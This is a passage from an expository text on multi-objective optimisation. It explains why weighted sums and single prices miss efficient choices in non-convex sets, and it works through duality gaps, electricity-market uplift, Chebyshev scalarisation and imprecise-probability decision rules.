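A jump alone doesn't prove there is a dent. On the straight front *x* + *y* = 1, the choice also jumps from one end to the other as *w* passes ½. But at exactly *w* = ½, every outcome on that line ties for first place, so all of them are supported, whereas on the square-root front only the two ends tie.

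Williams and Cai describe a method by Jin, Olhofer and Sendhoff that changes the weights during an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies a population of candidate solutions and keeps the better ones. The method can cover dented fronts in a single run. Because the search moves in steps, it can pass through the dent from one side to the other and record the outcomes it finds there. Still, no set of weights makes those outcomes the best available.

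### Missing points and uneven points

Das and Dennis (1997), in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, give a geometric explanation of the already well-known fact that varying the weights finds outcomes in every part of a front only if the front is convex. Their objectives are costs, so their convex front corresponds to one that bulges outwards when more is better.

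They also discuss a drawback that affects fronts without any dent. As Marler and Arora (2004), in *Survey of multi-objective optimization methods for engineering*, report, evenly spaced weights need not produce evenly spaced outcomes. The front *y* = 1 − *x*², with *x* between 0 and 1, is a simple example. It bulges outwards, so every outcome on it is supported. At weight *w* on apples, the best choice is *x* = *w*/(2(1 − *w*)), or 1 if that formula gives more than 1:

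| Weight on apples | Apples | Pears |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.98 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 or 1 | 1 | 0 |

Four of the eleven weights give the same outcome, and another four give outcomes close together at the other end. To space the apples evenly, we would need the weights *w* = 2*x*/(1 + 2*x*). Calculating those requires the slope of the front, which a designer usually doesn't know before exploring it.

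Uneven spacing is a much less serious problem than a dent. More closely spaced weights will fill any gap on this front, but no weights, however closely spaced, reach an outcome in a dent.

*Multiobjective Optimization* presents normal boundary intersection as a remedy for uneven spacing. With two objectives, we draw a line between the two extreme outcomes and mark evenly spaced points on it. From each mark, we search at right angles to the line for the outermost attainable outcome. The method also works where the front has a dent. On the square-root front, the search from the midpoint (½, ½) goes back towards the origin and finds (¼, ¼).

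### Weights as statements of preference

Marler and Arora also object to weights as a way to express preferences. Designers usually set the weights before seeing the results. In ranking methods, for example, the least important objective gets a weight of 1, the next a weight of 2, and so on. In other methods, people rate each objective or compare objectives two at a time. Marler and Arora warn that weights that seem satisfactory in advance may still produce an unacceptable solution, and the designer then has to choose new ones. If someone thinks apples are slightly more important than pears, a ranking method would assign weights of 2 and 1, and she would get ten apples and no pears from the fruit menu.

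They credit Messac (1996) with the point that a weighted sum can reproduce someone's preferences accurately only if the weights depend on the amounts of the objectives. The chooser who ranks harvests by apples multiplied by pears is an example, because the rate at which she would trade one fruit for the other changes with how much of each she has.

Suppose she owns the farm with the square-root front. Her favourite harvest is (¼, ¼), which has the largest product, and her exchange rate there is one to one. A consultant who asks her for that rate will get the right answer, but if he then maximises a weighted sum with equal weights, he will recommend growing only one fruit. The product is then zero, so she ranks that harvest lowest on the front.

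*Unique Preference Aggregation in Design and Decision Making* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that a weighted average of standardised scores is the only admissible way to combine criteria. It builds on a theory of measurement by Barzilai in which only differences between preference scores have meaning. The proof about C still holds under this theory. Standardising only shifts and rescales the scores, so if preference scores rise in proportion to the amount of fruit, C still loses at all weights. Someone who accepts the theory must therefore conclude either that choosing C is a mistake or that the chooser's preference scores are not proportional to fruit. Those conclusions depend on the theory's axioms about measurement and can't be derived from efficiency, because C is efficient.

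### Finding the missing outcomes with floors

Outcomes in a dent are easy to specify without weights. The epsilon-constraint method, which Marler and Arora credit to Haimes and colleagues (1971), optimises one objective and sets a limit on each of the others. When more is better, the limits are floors. On the fruit menu, we can maximise apples subject to a minimum number of pears:

| Minimum number of pears | Choice |
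|---|---|
| 0 | A |
| above 0, up to 4 | C |
| above 4, up to 10 | B |
| above 10 | none possible |

On the square-root front, a floor of ¼ on pears leads to (¼, ¼), and other floors between 0 and 1 lead to every other outcome on the front.

The method can reach any efficient outcome *x*, whatever the shape of the attainable set. To reach *x*, it maximises one objective and sets the floor for each of the others at the amount *x* provides. No option that meets these floors can provide more of the maximised objective than *x* does, because it would then provide at least as much of everything and more of one thing, and *x* would not be efficient. De Weer and colleagues state this theorem for costs, with upper limits instead of floors.

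They also state that whatever the method selects is at least weakly efficient, but it may be wasteful. If the fruit menu had a fourth option with 4 apples and 3 pears, a floor of 3 pears would leave it tied with C for the most apples, and the method could return either. Marler and Arora note that a solution is fully Pareto optimal if it is unique. If options tie, choosing the one with the most pears avoids a wasteful result.

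Floors have practical advantages too. *Multiobjective Optimization* strongly prefers them to weights, partly because a floor is an amount of something the designer cares about and so is easier to choose than a weight. It considers the method not much harder to use, although *Pseudoconvex Problems in Operational Decision Systems* (2026) describes it as more demanding to compute. Other methods combine floors with weights. Williams and Cai describe one by Kim and de Weck that begins with an ordinary weighted sum and then adds constraints to steer the search into unexplored parts of the front, including dents. (Non-linear scores can also reach the missing outcomes, as a later section explains.)

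A floor also produces a marginal rate. In the fencing example, *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* fixes the area at 10 square metres and minimises the perimeter. The solution is a square with sides of about 3.16 metres and a perimeter of about 12.6 metres. The multiplier is about 0.63, so a slightly larger plot would need about 0.63 metres more fence per extra square metre.

Suppose we replace the minimum area with a credit of 0.63 metres of fence for every square metre enclosed. The square with an area of 10 then has a net fence length of about 6.3 metres, the highest of any square. The net length is close to zero for a tiny square and negative for one with sides longer than about 6.3 metres. Minimizing fence length under the area requirement therefore selects the intended plot, but minimizing net length at the price derived from that requirement does not.

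## How much prices miss under a fixed budget: the duality gap

In the fencing example, we replaced a minimum area with a price on land, and the price led to the wrong plot. Optimisers often replace a constraint with a price because the resulting problem is easier to solve. They measure the resulting error by the duality gap, which is the difference between the best value any option reaches while meeting the constraint and the best bound on that value that can be calculated using prices.

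### A price in place of a floor

Suppose we want as many pears as possible from the fruit menu but need at least 4 apples. B has no apples and A has no pears, so the best option is C, with 4 pears.

Now drop the requirement. Instead, credit the chooser with *λ* pears for every apple above 4, and charge *λ* pears for every apple short of 4. Each option then has the score

pears + *λ*(apples − 4).

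This score is the Lagrangian of the problem, and *λ* is the price of an apple in pears, which must not be negative. The scores at several prices are:

| Price of an apple | A | B | C | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| 2 | 12 | 2 | 4 | 12 |

The highest score never falls below 4, the most pears we can get while meeting the requirement. This is an instance of weak duality. An option that meets the requirement incurs no charge, so its score is at least its number of pears. The highest score on the whole menu is therefore at least the best result that meets the requirement. This holds at every price and for an attainable set of any shape.

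Every price thus gives an upper bound on the number of pears, and the dual problem is to find the price with the lowest bound. Here that price is 1 and the bound is 6. Since C gives 4 pears, the duality gap is 2.

On a graph with apples on the horizontal axis and pears on the vertical axis, an option's score is the height at 4 apples of the line that passes through the option and falls by *λ* pears per apple. At a price of 1, the highest such line passes through both A and B, and its height at 4 apples is 6, directly above C. Any other line that has all three options on or below it is at least as high at that point. The gap of 2 is therefore the vertical distance from C up to the line AB.

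On the square-root front, requiring at least ¼ of apples allows at most ¼ of pears, while the line between the two ends is at ¾, so the gap is ½. The fencing example is worse, because the gap is the entire 12.6 metres. We are minimising there, so prices give lower bounds on the length of fence. With no credit for land, the fence can be as short as we like, and with any positive credit, the net length can fall without limit, as we saw. The best lower bound is therefore zero.

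### A hospital that refuses its best buy

Give Robert, the hospital administrator, a budget of $10 million and three options, each of which he must fund in full or not at all:

| Option | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | $6 million | 60 | $100,000 |
| Q | $5 million | 45 | about $111,000 |
| R | $5 million | 45 | about $111,000 |

He can afford any one of them, or both Q and R. Together, Q and R save 90 lives, while P saves 60, so he should fund Q and R and refuse P, even though P saves the most lives per dollar.

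No price per life explains this decision. Funding Q makes sense only if a life is worth at least $111,000, and refusing P makes sense only if a life is worth at most $100,000. In Yudkowsky's argument, a pattern like this meant that Robert could save more lives by moving money to the cheaper option. Here he can't, because cancelling Q frees only $5 million and P costs $6 million. Cancelling both Q and R would pay for P but save 30 fewer lives. Robert spends every dollar, and no package within his budget saves more people. (Yudkowsky's condition on the size of options excludes such cases.)

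If Robert used a single cutoff price, he would do worse. With a cutoff between $100,000 and $111,000 per life, he would fund P alone, save 60 lives and leave $4 million unspent. With a higher cutoff he would want all three options, which together cost $16 million, and with a lower one he would fund nothing.

To find the duality gap, let *λ* be the price of a million dollars in lives. The score of a package is the number of lives it saves plus *λ* times the millions left over, or minus *λ* times the millions overspent. We can find the highest score by considering each option separately. An empty package scores 10*λ*, adding P changes the score by 60 − 6*λ*, and adding Q or R changes it by 45 − 5*λ*. We include an option only if the change is positive:

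| Lives per million dollars | Empty package | Gain from P | Gain from Q and R | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80 | 12 | 10 | 102 |
| 9 | 90 | 6 | 0 | 96 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The lowest bound is 96 lives, so the gap is 6. This gap is the error from describing Robert's problem with prices. He didn't fail to save six more people, since no package he can afford saves 96.

### The gap at other budgets

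If Robert could fund part of an option, he could buy all of P and four fifths of Q. This would cost exactly $10 million and save 60 + 36 = 96 lives, equal to the bound.

The two numbers agree because, at any given prices, a mixture never scores higher than the best option in it, so replacing a menu with its convex hull leaves the bound unchanged. On the hull, the lowest bound is also the best attainable value. Dey and Xu (2026) state the general result for minimisation in *Asymptotically Strong Dual of Smooth Nonconvex Problems*. Under a regularity condition, the dual problem has the same value as the original problem with each set of options replaced by its convex hull. The condition holds, for example, when the hulls are polyhedra, as with any finite menu.

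Dey and Xu also point out that whether the gap disappears depends on the convexity of the set of results, meaning the combinations of objective and resource use that the options produce. Textbooks often give the convexity of the sets of options as the condition, which is sufficient but not necessary.

The gap therefore measures how deep the dent is at one particular budget, and it can vanish at another:

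| Budget | Best affordable package | Lives saved | Bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | Q or R | 45 | 50 | 5 |
| $6 million | P | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| $9 million | P | 60 | 87 | 27 |
| $10 million | Q and R | 90 | 96 | 6 |
| $11 million | P and either Q or R | 105 | 105 | 0 |
| $15 million | P and either Q or R | 105 | 141 | 36 |
| $16 million | P, Q and R | 150 | 150 | 0 |

With one more million in the budget, Robert's choice is again consistent with a single price. At 9 lives per million, P is worth more than it costs, while Q and R are worth exactly what they cost, so he may fund either Q or R and refuse the other.

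The gap of 27 at $9 million has a different cause from the gap of 6 at $10 million. P does have supporting prices if we count unspent money as the second objective, since any price from 9 to 10 lives per million makes P alone the best package. But Robert has $3 million left, which buys nothing, and the priced score credits him with 9 lives for each of those millions. A positive gap therefore shows that a choice has no supporting prices only if the choice uses up the budget, as Q and R do. (With many small options the gap is usually a small part of the total, for reasons that belong to a later section, as does the use of such prices in constrained reinforcement learning.)

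### Power plants that lose money at the market price

Dey and Xu describe an economic interpretation of the duality gap. Several firms share a scarce resource, and each does what is best for itself at the going price. The gap measures how far the market is from a competitive equilibrium, in which one set of prices makes everyone content with their part of the plan. Flåm and Jourani (2006) point out in *Prices and Pareto Optima* that when tastes or technologies are not convex, an efficient plan may not be such an equilibrium at any prices.

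In electricity markets, this gap costs people money. A power plant may have to burn fuel before it produces any electricity, and once running, it may have a minimum output. The grid operator collects offers from the plants, decides which to start and how much each should produce, and then sets a price for electricity.

*Convex Hull Pricing in Electricity Markets* (Schiro, Zheng and colleagues, 2015) gives a small example. Customers need 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) in one hour. Generator 1 is already running and can produce up to 90 MWh at $20 per MWh. Generator 2 is off and can produce either nothing or exactly 15 MWh. Running it costs $100 per MWh plus a fixed $300 for the hour, or $1,800 in total. The only way to meet demand is to start Generator 2 and reduce Generator 1 to 85 MWh, at a total cost of $3,500.

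An additional MWh would come from Generator 1 and cost $20, so $20 is the marginal rate. At that price, Generator 2 receives $300 in revenue and loses $1,500. It covers its costs only at $120 or more, but at any price above $20, Generator 1 would make more profit by producing 90 MWh than 85. So no single price supports the plan, even though it is the cheapest possible.

Operators deal with this by making side payments, known as uplift. A make-whole payment covers a plant's loss. A payment for lost opportunity goes further and gives the plant the highest profit it could have made at the market price if it had chosen its own output. The full side payments in the example depend on the price:

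| Price per MWh | Due to Generator 1 | Due to Generator 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $0 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| $70 | $250 | $750 | $1,000 |
| $120 | $500 | $0 | $500 |
| $150 | $650 | $0 | $650 |

The smallest total, $500, is exactly the duality gap. To see why, let the price be *p*. The plants sell 100 MWh at a cost of $3,500, so their actual profits add up to 100*p* − 3,500. The side payments make up the difference between these profits and the highest profits the plants could make at that price. They therefore equal

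3,500 − (100*p* − highest profits).

The expression in brackets is the Lagrangian's lower bound on the cost of meeting demand. At $120, Generator 1 could make $9,000 and Generator 2 nothing, so the bound is 12,000 − 9,000 = $3,000. No other price gives a higher bound, and the gap is $500. The gap would be zero at a demand of 90 or 105 MWh.

Convex hull pricing chooses the price that minimises total side payments. Schiro and colleagues trace it to *Market-Clearing Electricity Prices and Energy Uplift* (Gribik, Hogan and Pope, 2007), which compares three ways of setting a uniform price and the uplift each requires. The curve of total cost against demand has jumps and dents, and the method is named for setting the price to the slope of that curve's convex hull.

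Reducing side payments is attractive because, as Schiro and colleagues explain, they vary by plant, lack transparency, and are hard for buyers and sellers to hedge against. But convex hull pricing can also discourage efficient purchases. At $120, a factory that values another MWh at $50 will not buy it, although Generator 1 could supply it for $20. A price of $20 would lead the factory to buy it, but requires three times as much uplift. Schiro and colleagues consider the best pricing method open to debate. *Pricing Optimal Outcomes in Coupled and Non-Convex Markets* (Ahunbay, Bichler and Knörr, 2022) reports that power markets currently use rules of thumb based on the dual of a relaxed version of the problem.

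PJM, which runs the grid in 13 American states and the District of Columbia, paid $764.8 million in uplift in 2025, up from $269.8 million in 2024, according to Monitoring Analytics' *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026). The 2025 uplift was just under 1% of PJM's total billing of $80.49 billion. In the first half of 2026, uplift charges came to $1,132.5 million, nearly twice as much as in the first half of 2025, according to Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Finds PJM Wholesale Electricity Markets Competitive* (2026).

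These totals are not duality gaps, because PJM doesn't set full convex hull prices, so its side payments may not be the smallest possible. Some of the non-convexity may also be avoidable, since owners have less reason to make their plants more flexible when the operator covers the cost of inflexibility.

Hübner (2025), in *Approximate Equilibria in Nonconvex Markets*, found that the European day-ahead auction reached an equilibrium on about 80% of days in 2023 in some countries, but on only about 10% in others. Hübner attributes the difference to the proportion of indivisible bids.

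### Separate prices for starting up

One might object that the operator has simply priced too few things. O'Neill, Sotkiewicz and colleagues (2001), in *Equilibrium Prices in Markets With Nonconvexities*, which appeared in its final form as *Efficient Market-Clearing Prices in Markets with Nonconvexities* (2005), propose treating a start-up as a commodity with its own price. Their method has three steps:

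1. Find the cheapest plan, including all the yes-or-no decisions about which plants to run.
2. Fix those decisions at their best values. What remains is a linear problem, which is convex.
3. Solve the linear problem and read off its multipliers. The multiplier on demand is the price of electricity, and the multiplier on each fixed decision is the price of that start-up.

In the two-generator example, electricity costs $20 per MWh and Generator 2 earns $1,500 for starting up. It receives $1,800 in total, exactly its cost, and neither generator could increase its profit by changing its output. The $1,500 equals the make-whole payment at a price of $20, but here it is the price of a service, starting up.

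O'Neill and colleagues apply the method to a problem that the economist Herbert Scarf published in 1994. Two types of plant can supply a fixed demand of 61 units:

| | Smokestack | High Tech |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 16 | 7 |
| Construction cost | 53 | 30 |
| Cost per unit produced | 3 | 2 |
| Average cost at full capacity | 6.3125 | 6.2857 |

The cheapest plan, at a total cost of 388, is to build three Smokestack and two High Tech plants, with one Smokestack plant producing 15 units and the other four plants running at full capacity. At a price of 2 or 3 per unit, nobody would build a plant. At 6.3125, the Smokestack plant that produces 15 units loses money, while High Tech plants are profitable, so firms would keep building them without limit. At 6.2857, High Tech plants break even, but all the Smokestack plants lose money.

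The duality gap here is small, at about 4.6, or 1.2% of the cost. The best bound comes from pricing all 61 units at 6.2857, for a total of about 383.4. Still, no single price supports the plan. With separate prices, every plant breaks even if it is paid 3 per unit plus 53 for building a Smokestack plant or 23 for building a High Tech plant.

Gomory and Baumol noticed in 1960 that prices may fail to support an efficient plan when goods are indivisible, and they regarded the extra prices needed to fix this as artificial. O'Neill and colleagues disagree, arguing that the problem arises because the list of commodities is incomplete. This is a reasonable answer for a market operator, who can pay for start-ups and so induce firms to follow the efficient plan. But the operator must find that plan before computing the prices, so the prices cannot replace the search for it.

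Separate prices give less support to the claim that efficient choices reveal consistent values. Suppose we price Robert's budget at 9 lives per million dollars and add a surcharge of 6 lives to option P. Q and R then score 90, and no other package scores more, so these prices support his choice. The surcharge equals the duality gap, but it is a price on P itself, not on lives or money.

The same device would support bad decisions. If Robert funded only R, he would save 45 lives and leave half his budget unused. With a price of zero on money and surcharges of 60 lives on P and 45 on Q, no other package would score higher than R alone. O'Neill and colleagues avoid such cases by starting from an optimal plan. Separate prices can be found for any set of yes-or-no decisions, so an observer who doesn't know whether the plan is optimal can't treat them as evidence that the chooser values lives and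 money consistently.

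## The case that a choice without supporting prices can still be coherent

Robert, the hospital administrator, funds Q and R because no other package he can afford saves as many lives. No price per life explains his choice, but the number of lives saved is a utility function, and he maximises it. The fruit menu is similar. C has no supporting prices, so nobody whose utility is a weighted sum of apples and pears would choose it, but other utility functions rank it first:

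| Option | Apples | Pears | Sum | Smaller of the two amounts | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 16 |

A baker whose tarts each need one apple and one pear cares about the smaller of the two amounts. The ranking from earlier sections uses the product of the amounts, so the exchange rate between the fruits depends on how much of each the chooser has.

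Anyone who ranks baskets by a single number has a complete ranking, which compares every pair of baskets. The ranking is also transitive, so if she prefers C to A and A to some other basket, she prefers C to that basket too. She accepts only trades that raise her score, so she can't be led to pay for a series of trades that returns her to the basket she started with. Choosing C, which no prices support, therefore rules out a utility function that is linear in apples and pears, but not every utility function.

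### A score for every efficient outcome

Take any efficient outcome *c* that has a positive amount of every objective, and score each outcome *x* by its smallest ratio to *c*:

*u*(*x*) = min(*x*₁/*c*₁, …, *x*ₙ/*c*ₙ).

The outcome *c* scores 1. Any outcome that scores 1 or more has at least as much of every objective as *c*, and because *c* is efficient, it is the only attainable outcome that does. So *c* alone has the highest attainable score, whatever the shape of the attainable set.

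The harvest of 0.04 tons of apples and 0.64 tons of pears lies in the dent of the square-root front. If we divide apples by 0.04 and pears by 0.64 and take the smaller result as the score, this harvest scores 1, the even split scores about 0.39, and the single-fruit harvests score 0. The divisors act as weights but not as exchange rates, because starting from the chosen harvest, no amount of extra pears makes up for a lost apple.

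The ratio is undefined if *c* scores zero on any objective. Optimisers usually avoid this problem by measuring how far each outcome falls short of a reference point that is better than *c* in every objective. They multiply each shortfall by a weight and choose the outcome whose largest weighted shortfall, called the weighted Chebyshev score, is smallest. With a reference point of (10, 10) and equal weights, the largest shortfall is 10 for A and B and 6 for C, so C wins. To select a given *c*, we set each weight to 1 divided by the shortfall of *c* in that objective, and the argument above applies again. *Integral Global Optimality Conditions and an Algorithm for Multiobjective Problems* (2022) states the general theorem that minimising this score can find every weakly Pareto optimal outcome, without assuming convexity.

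The word "weakly" is needed because baskets can tie. The baker is indifferent between (4, 4) and (4, 6), so she might give away two pears for nothing, and a program that maximised her score might return (4, 4). *An interactive weighted Tchebycheff procedure for multiple objective programming* (Steuer and Choo, 1983) addresses this by adding a small multiple of the total to the score. *Augmenting Bi-objective Branch and Bound by Scalarization-Based Information* (2023) uses this version to search for unsupported outcomes between two known supported ones, taking the best value of each objective in the pair as the reference point. For A and B, that point is (10, 10).

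The extra term can make the score miss some outcomes. Suppose we score each outcome by its smallest excess over *c* in any one good, plus *ε* times its total excess. Then *c* scores 0. A rival that gains *g* of one good and loses *l* of the other scores −*l* + *ε*(*g* − *l*), which is positive if *g*/*l* is greater than 1 + 1/*ε*. With *ε* at 0.01, the score therefore misses any outcome from which we could gain more than 101 pears per apple lost. Wierzbicki (1998), in *Reference Point Methods in Vector Optimization and Decision Support*, derives the same bound for any number of objectives. On a short menu, a small enough *ε* always avoids this problem, and for C any *ε* below 2 is small enough.

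On the quarter disc, no *ε* is small enough to select the all-apples outcome, because the number of pears gained per apple lost has no upper bound. A differently shaped utility function still selects it, for example the number of apples plus a thousandth of the cube of the number of pears. This function increases with both fruits, so maximising it never wastes fruit.

*Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* tests several scores on a non-convex cost front, using 99 weights from 0.01 to 0.99. Unlike the weighted sum, both the Chebyshev score with a tie-breaking term and a product of "desirabilities", which rate each cost from 0 to 1, select compromises between the two ends of the front.

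Such scores may also be closer to how people describe what they want. Wierzbicki (1979), in *The Use of Reference Objectives in Multiobjective Optimization*, remarks that nobody in a supermarket thinks about preferences between bundles of commodities. A shopper has goals, such as milk, bread and a shirt for his son, and improves on them if he has money left. A reference point can express such goals, even unreachable ones. If someone asks for 6 apples and 6 pears, C misses by at most 2 in either fruit, while A and B each miss by 6 in one. If she asks for 9 apples and 1 pear, A comes closest.

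The score also has to reward outcomes that exceed the goal. If the goal were (3, 3) and the menu included it, a program that minimised the distance to the goal would choose it, even though C has more of both fruits. In his later paper, Wierzbicki treats this as the basic flaw of methods that minimise distance.

### How much the indifference curves must bend

A non-linear utility function can still lead to an extreme choice. An indifference curve joins all the outcomes that a chooser ranks equally, and *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* places the chooser's best outcome where the front meets the highest indifference curve that reaches it. With a weighted sum, these curves are straight lines. For the best outcome to lie in a dent in the front, they have to bend more than the front does.

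The square-root front, √*x* + √*y* = 1, shows exactly how much is enough. Suppose the chooser's utility is

(*x*ʳ + *y*ʳ)^(1/*r*),

where *r* is at most 1 and not zero. At *r* = 1 this is the sum. As *r* approaches 0, the ranking approaches the ranking by product, and as *r* decreases without limit, it approaches the ranking by the smaller amount.

If a share *s* of the land is under apples, the harvest is *x* = *s*² and *y* = (1 − *s*)², so

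*x*ʳ + *y*ʳ = *s*²ʳ + (1 − *s*)²ʳ.

When *r* is between 0 and ½, the exponent 2*r* is less than 1, so each term has diminishing returns and the sum is highest when the land is evenly divided. The even split is also best for negative *r*. When *r* is above ½, each term has increasing returns and the sum is highest at the ends. At *r* = ½, the sum is *s* + (1 − *s*) = 1 for every harvest.

| *r* | Utility of one fruit only | Utility of (0.04, 0.64) | Utility of (0.25, 0.25) | Best harvest |
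|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.50 | Either end |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.63 | Either end |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | All tie |
| 0.25 | 1 | 3.24 | 4 | Even split |
| −1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.13 | Even split |

(For *r* = −1, the zero is the limit as one of the fruits runs out.)

The choosers differ in how quickly their marginal rate of exchange changes as they move away from the even split. At the even split, they would all exchange one pear for one apple at the margin, which is also the slope of the front, so the marginal rate there can't explain the difference. If a chooser's apples fall from 0.25 tons to 0.04, the total pears she needs to be equally well off are 0.46 tons at *r* = 1, 0.64 at *r* = ½, and 0.87 at *r* = ¼. The farm can produce 0.64 tons of pears alongside 0.04 tons of apples, so the first chooser is better off moving, the second is indifferent, and the third stays at the even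 split.

An outcome is best only if no attainable outcome lies above its indifference curve. If both curves are smooth, the indifference curve must bend at least as much as the front near that outcome. At the even split, the second derivative is 8(1 − *r*) for the indifference curve and 4 for the front, so the two are equal at *r* = ½. This local test is not always sufficient, because an outcome further away may still be better, as on the farm with two growing methods.

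Shallower dents require less curvature. On the fruit menu, C gives a utility of 4 × 2^(1/*r*) for positive *r*, while A and B each give 10, so C is best when *r* is below about 0.76. If C were (1, 1), the dent would be deeper and *r* would have to be below about 0.30.

*Multi-objective scalarizations*, a tutorial with code, applies the same idea to costs. It raises each cost to a power *p*, adds the results and takes the *p*-th root. If we treat the shortfalls from (10, 10) as costs, A has a total of 10 at any *p*. C has a total of 12 at *p* = 1 but only about 8.5 at *p* = 2, so C becomes the best choice. As *p* increases further, the total approaches the Chebyshev score.

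### Safe bets

The same geometry applies to choice under uncertainty. The two fruits become two states of the world, a wet summer and a dry one, and the weights become their probabilities. Bet A pays $10 only if the summer is wet, bet B pays $10 only if it is dry, and bet C pays $4 either way.

Since C loses to A or B at any weights, a risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average payment, will never choose it, whatever probability *p* she gives to a wet summer. A risk-averse person may well choose it. If her utility is the square root of the payment, C gives her a utility of 2, while A and B each give an expected utility of about 1.6 when both summers are equally likely. She prefers C for any *p* between about 0.37 and 0.63. If her utility is instead the payment raised to a positive power *r* and the odds are even, C is best when *r* is below about 0.76, as in the fruit example.

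Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2016), in *A Note on Comparative Ambiguity Aversion and Justifiability*, use almost the same example, with a safe payment of 1/3 and two bets that each pay 1 in one state. They call an action justifiable if it is best for at least one belief about the states, and prove that greater risk aversion can make new actions justifiable but never makes a justifiable action unjustifiable. Weinstein (2016), in *The Effect of Changes in Risk Attitude on Strategic Behavior*, independently proved the corresponding result for games.

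A risk-averse person who is nearly certain of a wet summer will still take A, so risk aversion does not rule out A and B. She just needs to be more confident than a risk-neutral person, who takes A when *p* is at least 0.5. With square-root utility, she takes it when *p* is at least about 0.63.

Battigalli and colleagues prove a similar result for ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing the probabilities. It holds for their smooth model, in which the aversion can be as strong as we like but stays finite, but not for someone who considers only the worst case. Suppose we add a bet to their example that pays 2/7 in one state and 6/7 in the other. At even odds it averages 4/7, more than anything else on the menu, so a risk-neutral person can justify it. Someone who considers only the worst case can't justify it under any beliefs. If she thinks both states are possible, the safe payoff of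 1/3 is better than 2/7, and if she is sure of the state, one of the original bets pays 1.

The dominance argument against C also has a counterpart here. Pearce (1984) proved that a strategy in a finite two-player game is a best response to some belief about the opponent exactly when no mixed strategy, which chooses at random between ordinary ones, does better against everything the opponent might do. *A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011) points out that the condition has to include mixed strategies, since a strategy may never be a best response even though no single alternative dominates it. C is such a strategy in a game against the weather, because a coin flip between A and B pays $5 on average in both states. Pearce's lemma is the earlier convex-hull result with states in place of objectives.

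The payoffs in the lemma are utilities, however. For the person with square-root utility, the coin flip is worth about 1.6 in each state and C is worth 2, so the flip does not dominate C. The lemma therefore counts against C only if utility is linear in money or close to it. (The next section deals with what changes when the chooser can actually flip the coin.)

### One probability or several

C may also be defensible without a curved utility function. Suppose a risk-neutral person knows only that the probability of a wet summer is between 30% and 70%. C is at least as good as A if the probability is 40% or less, and at least as good as B if it is 60% or more. She can defend C against either A or B, but she needs a different probability for each comparison.

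Whether that is good enough is disputed. The philosopher Isaac Levi's rule, E-admissibility, allows an option only if a single probability in the range makes it the best of all the options. Under another rule, maximality, the probability may differ from rival to rival, as *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) explains. C is maximal but not E-admissible. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) names the statistician Peter Walley as the champion of maximality.

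Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares the rules on a coin whose probability of heads is between 28% and 70%. Three of his six options are enough to show the disagreement:

| Option | Heads | Tails | The safe option is at least as good if heads has a probability of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 4 | about 41% or more |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 35% or less |
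| 5 (safe) | 2.35 | 2.35 | |

No probability satisfies both conditions, so the safe option is maximal but not E-admissible. In support of Levi's side, Troffaes argues that choosing option 2 with a probability of 20% and option 3 with a probability of 80% gives an average of 2.4 on both heads and tails, which is better than the safe option's 2.35. He concludes that perhaps we should not consider the safe option optimal. The two rules always agree when there are only two options or when the set of available bets is convex, so their disagreement depends on the same condition as the existence of supporting prices.

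*Archimedean Choice Functions* (De Bock, 2020) uniquely characterises each rule by its own set of axioms, so choosing between the rules means choosing between those sets of axioms.

The same defence applies to the fruit example. C is at least as good as A if an apple is worth two thirds of a pear or less, and at least as good as B if an apple is worth one and a half pears or more. Someone undecided between these rates could defend C against each alternative separately. But her position is weaker than the baker's, because she has no complete ranking and so no utility function. Under Levi's rule, she would have to reject C.

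A more cautious rule compares the lowest expected payment of each option over the whole range of probabilities. This is 2.35 for the safe option and 2.28 for option 3, so the rule chooses the safe option outright. The rule ranks every pair of options, but Troffaes notes that Seidenfeld has argued against it for decisions made in sequence, so its coherence in a single choice may not extend to a series of choices.

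### How much one choice can show

One objection to the smallest-ratio score is that it explains very little, because it fits any efficient choice with positive amounts of every good. If the chooser had taken another efficient basket, we would have changed the divisors and found a utility function for that one instead. On a short menu, saying that she maximises some utility function that increases with both fruits is equivalent to saying that her choice is efficient, so mentioning utility adds nothing.

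Battigalli and colleagues point out that as ambiguity aversion increases, more actions become justifiable, so an observer who knows the chooser's attitudes can rule out fewer of them. On the fruit menu, an observer who assumes linear utility predicts A or B. One who allows any amount of curvature predicts A, B or C, which is the whole menu. In his earlier paper, Wierzbicki uses his score to approximate the decision maker's preferences locally while asking her what she thinks of each proposal. He explicitly does not assume that the score is her utility function.

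The objection is correct that the construction does not explain the choice of C, but the construction is only meant to refute the claim that an efficient and coherent chooser must act as if each good had a fixed price. One coherent ranking that puts C first is enough to refute it, whether or not anyone holds that ranking. The same objection applies to prices. In a convex set, every efficient choice has supporting prices, so finding prices that fit one choice reveals no more about the chooser than finding a smallest-ratio score that fits it.

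A single choice is more informative if we have some independent idea of the utility function's shape, as we often do. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* gives the example of a car buyer who gains hardly anything from a top speed above 180 kilometres per hour. If we assume a utility function from the family (*x*ʳ + *y*ʳ)^(1/*r*), choosing C from the fruit menu shows that *r* is at most about 0.76, and choosing the even split on the square-root front shows that it is at most ½.

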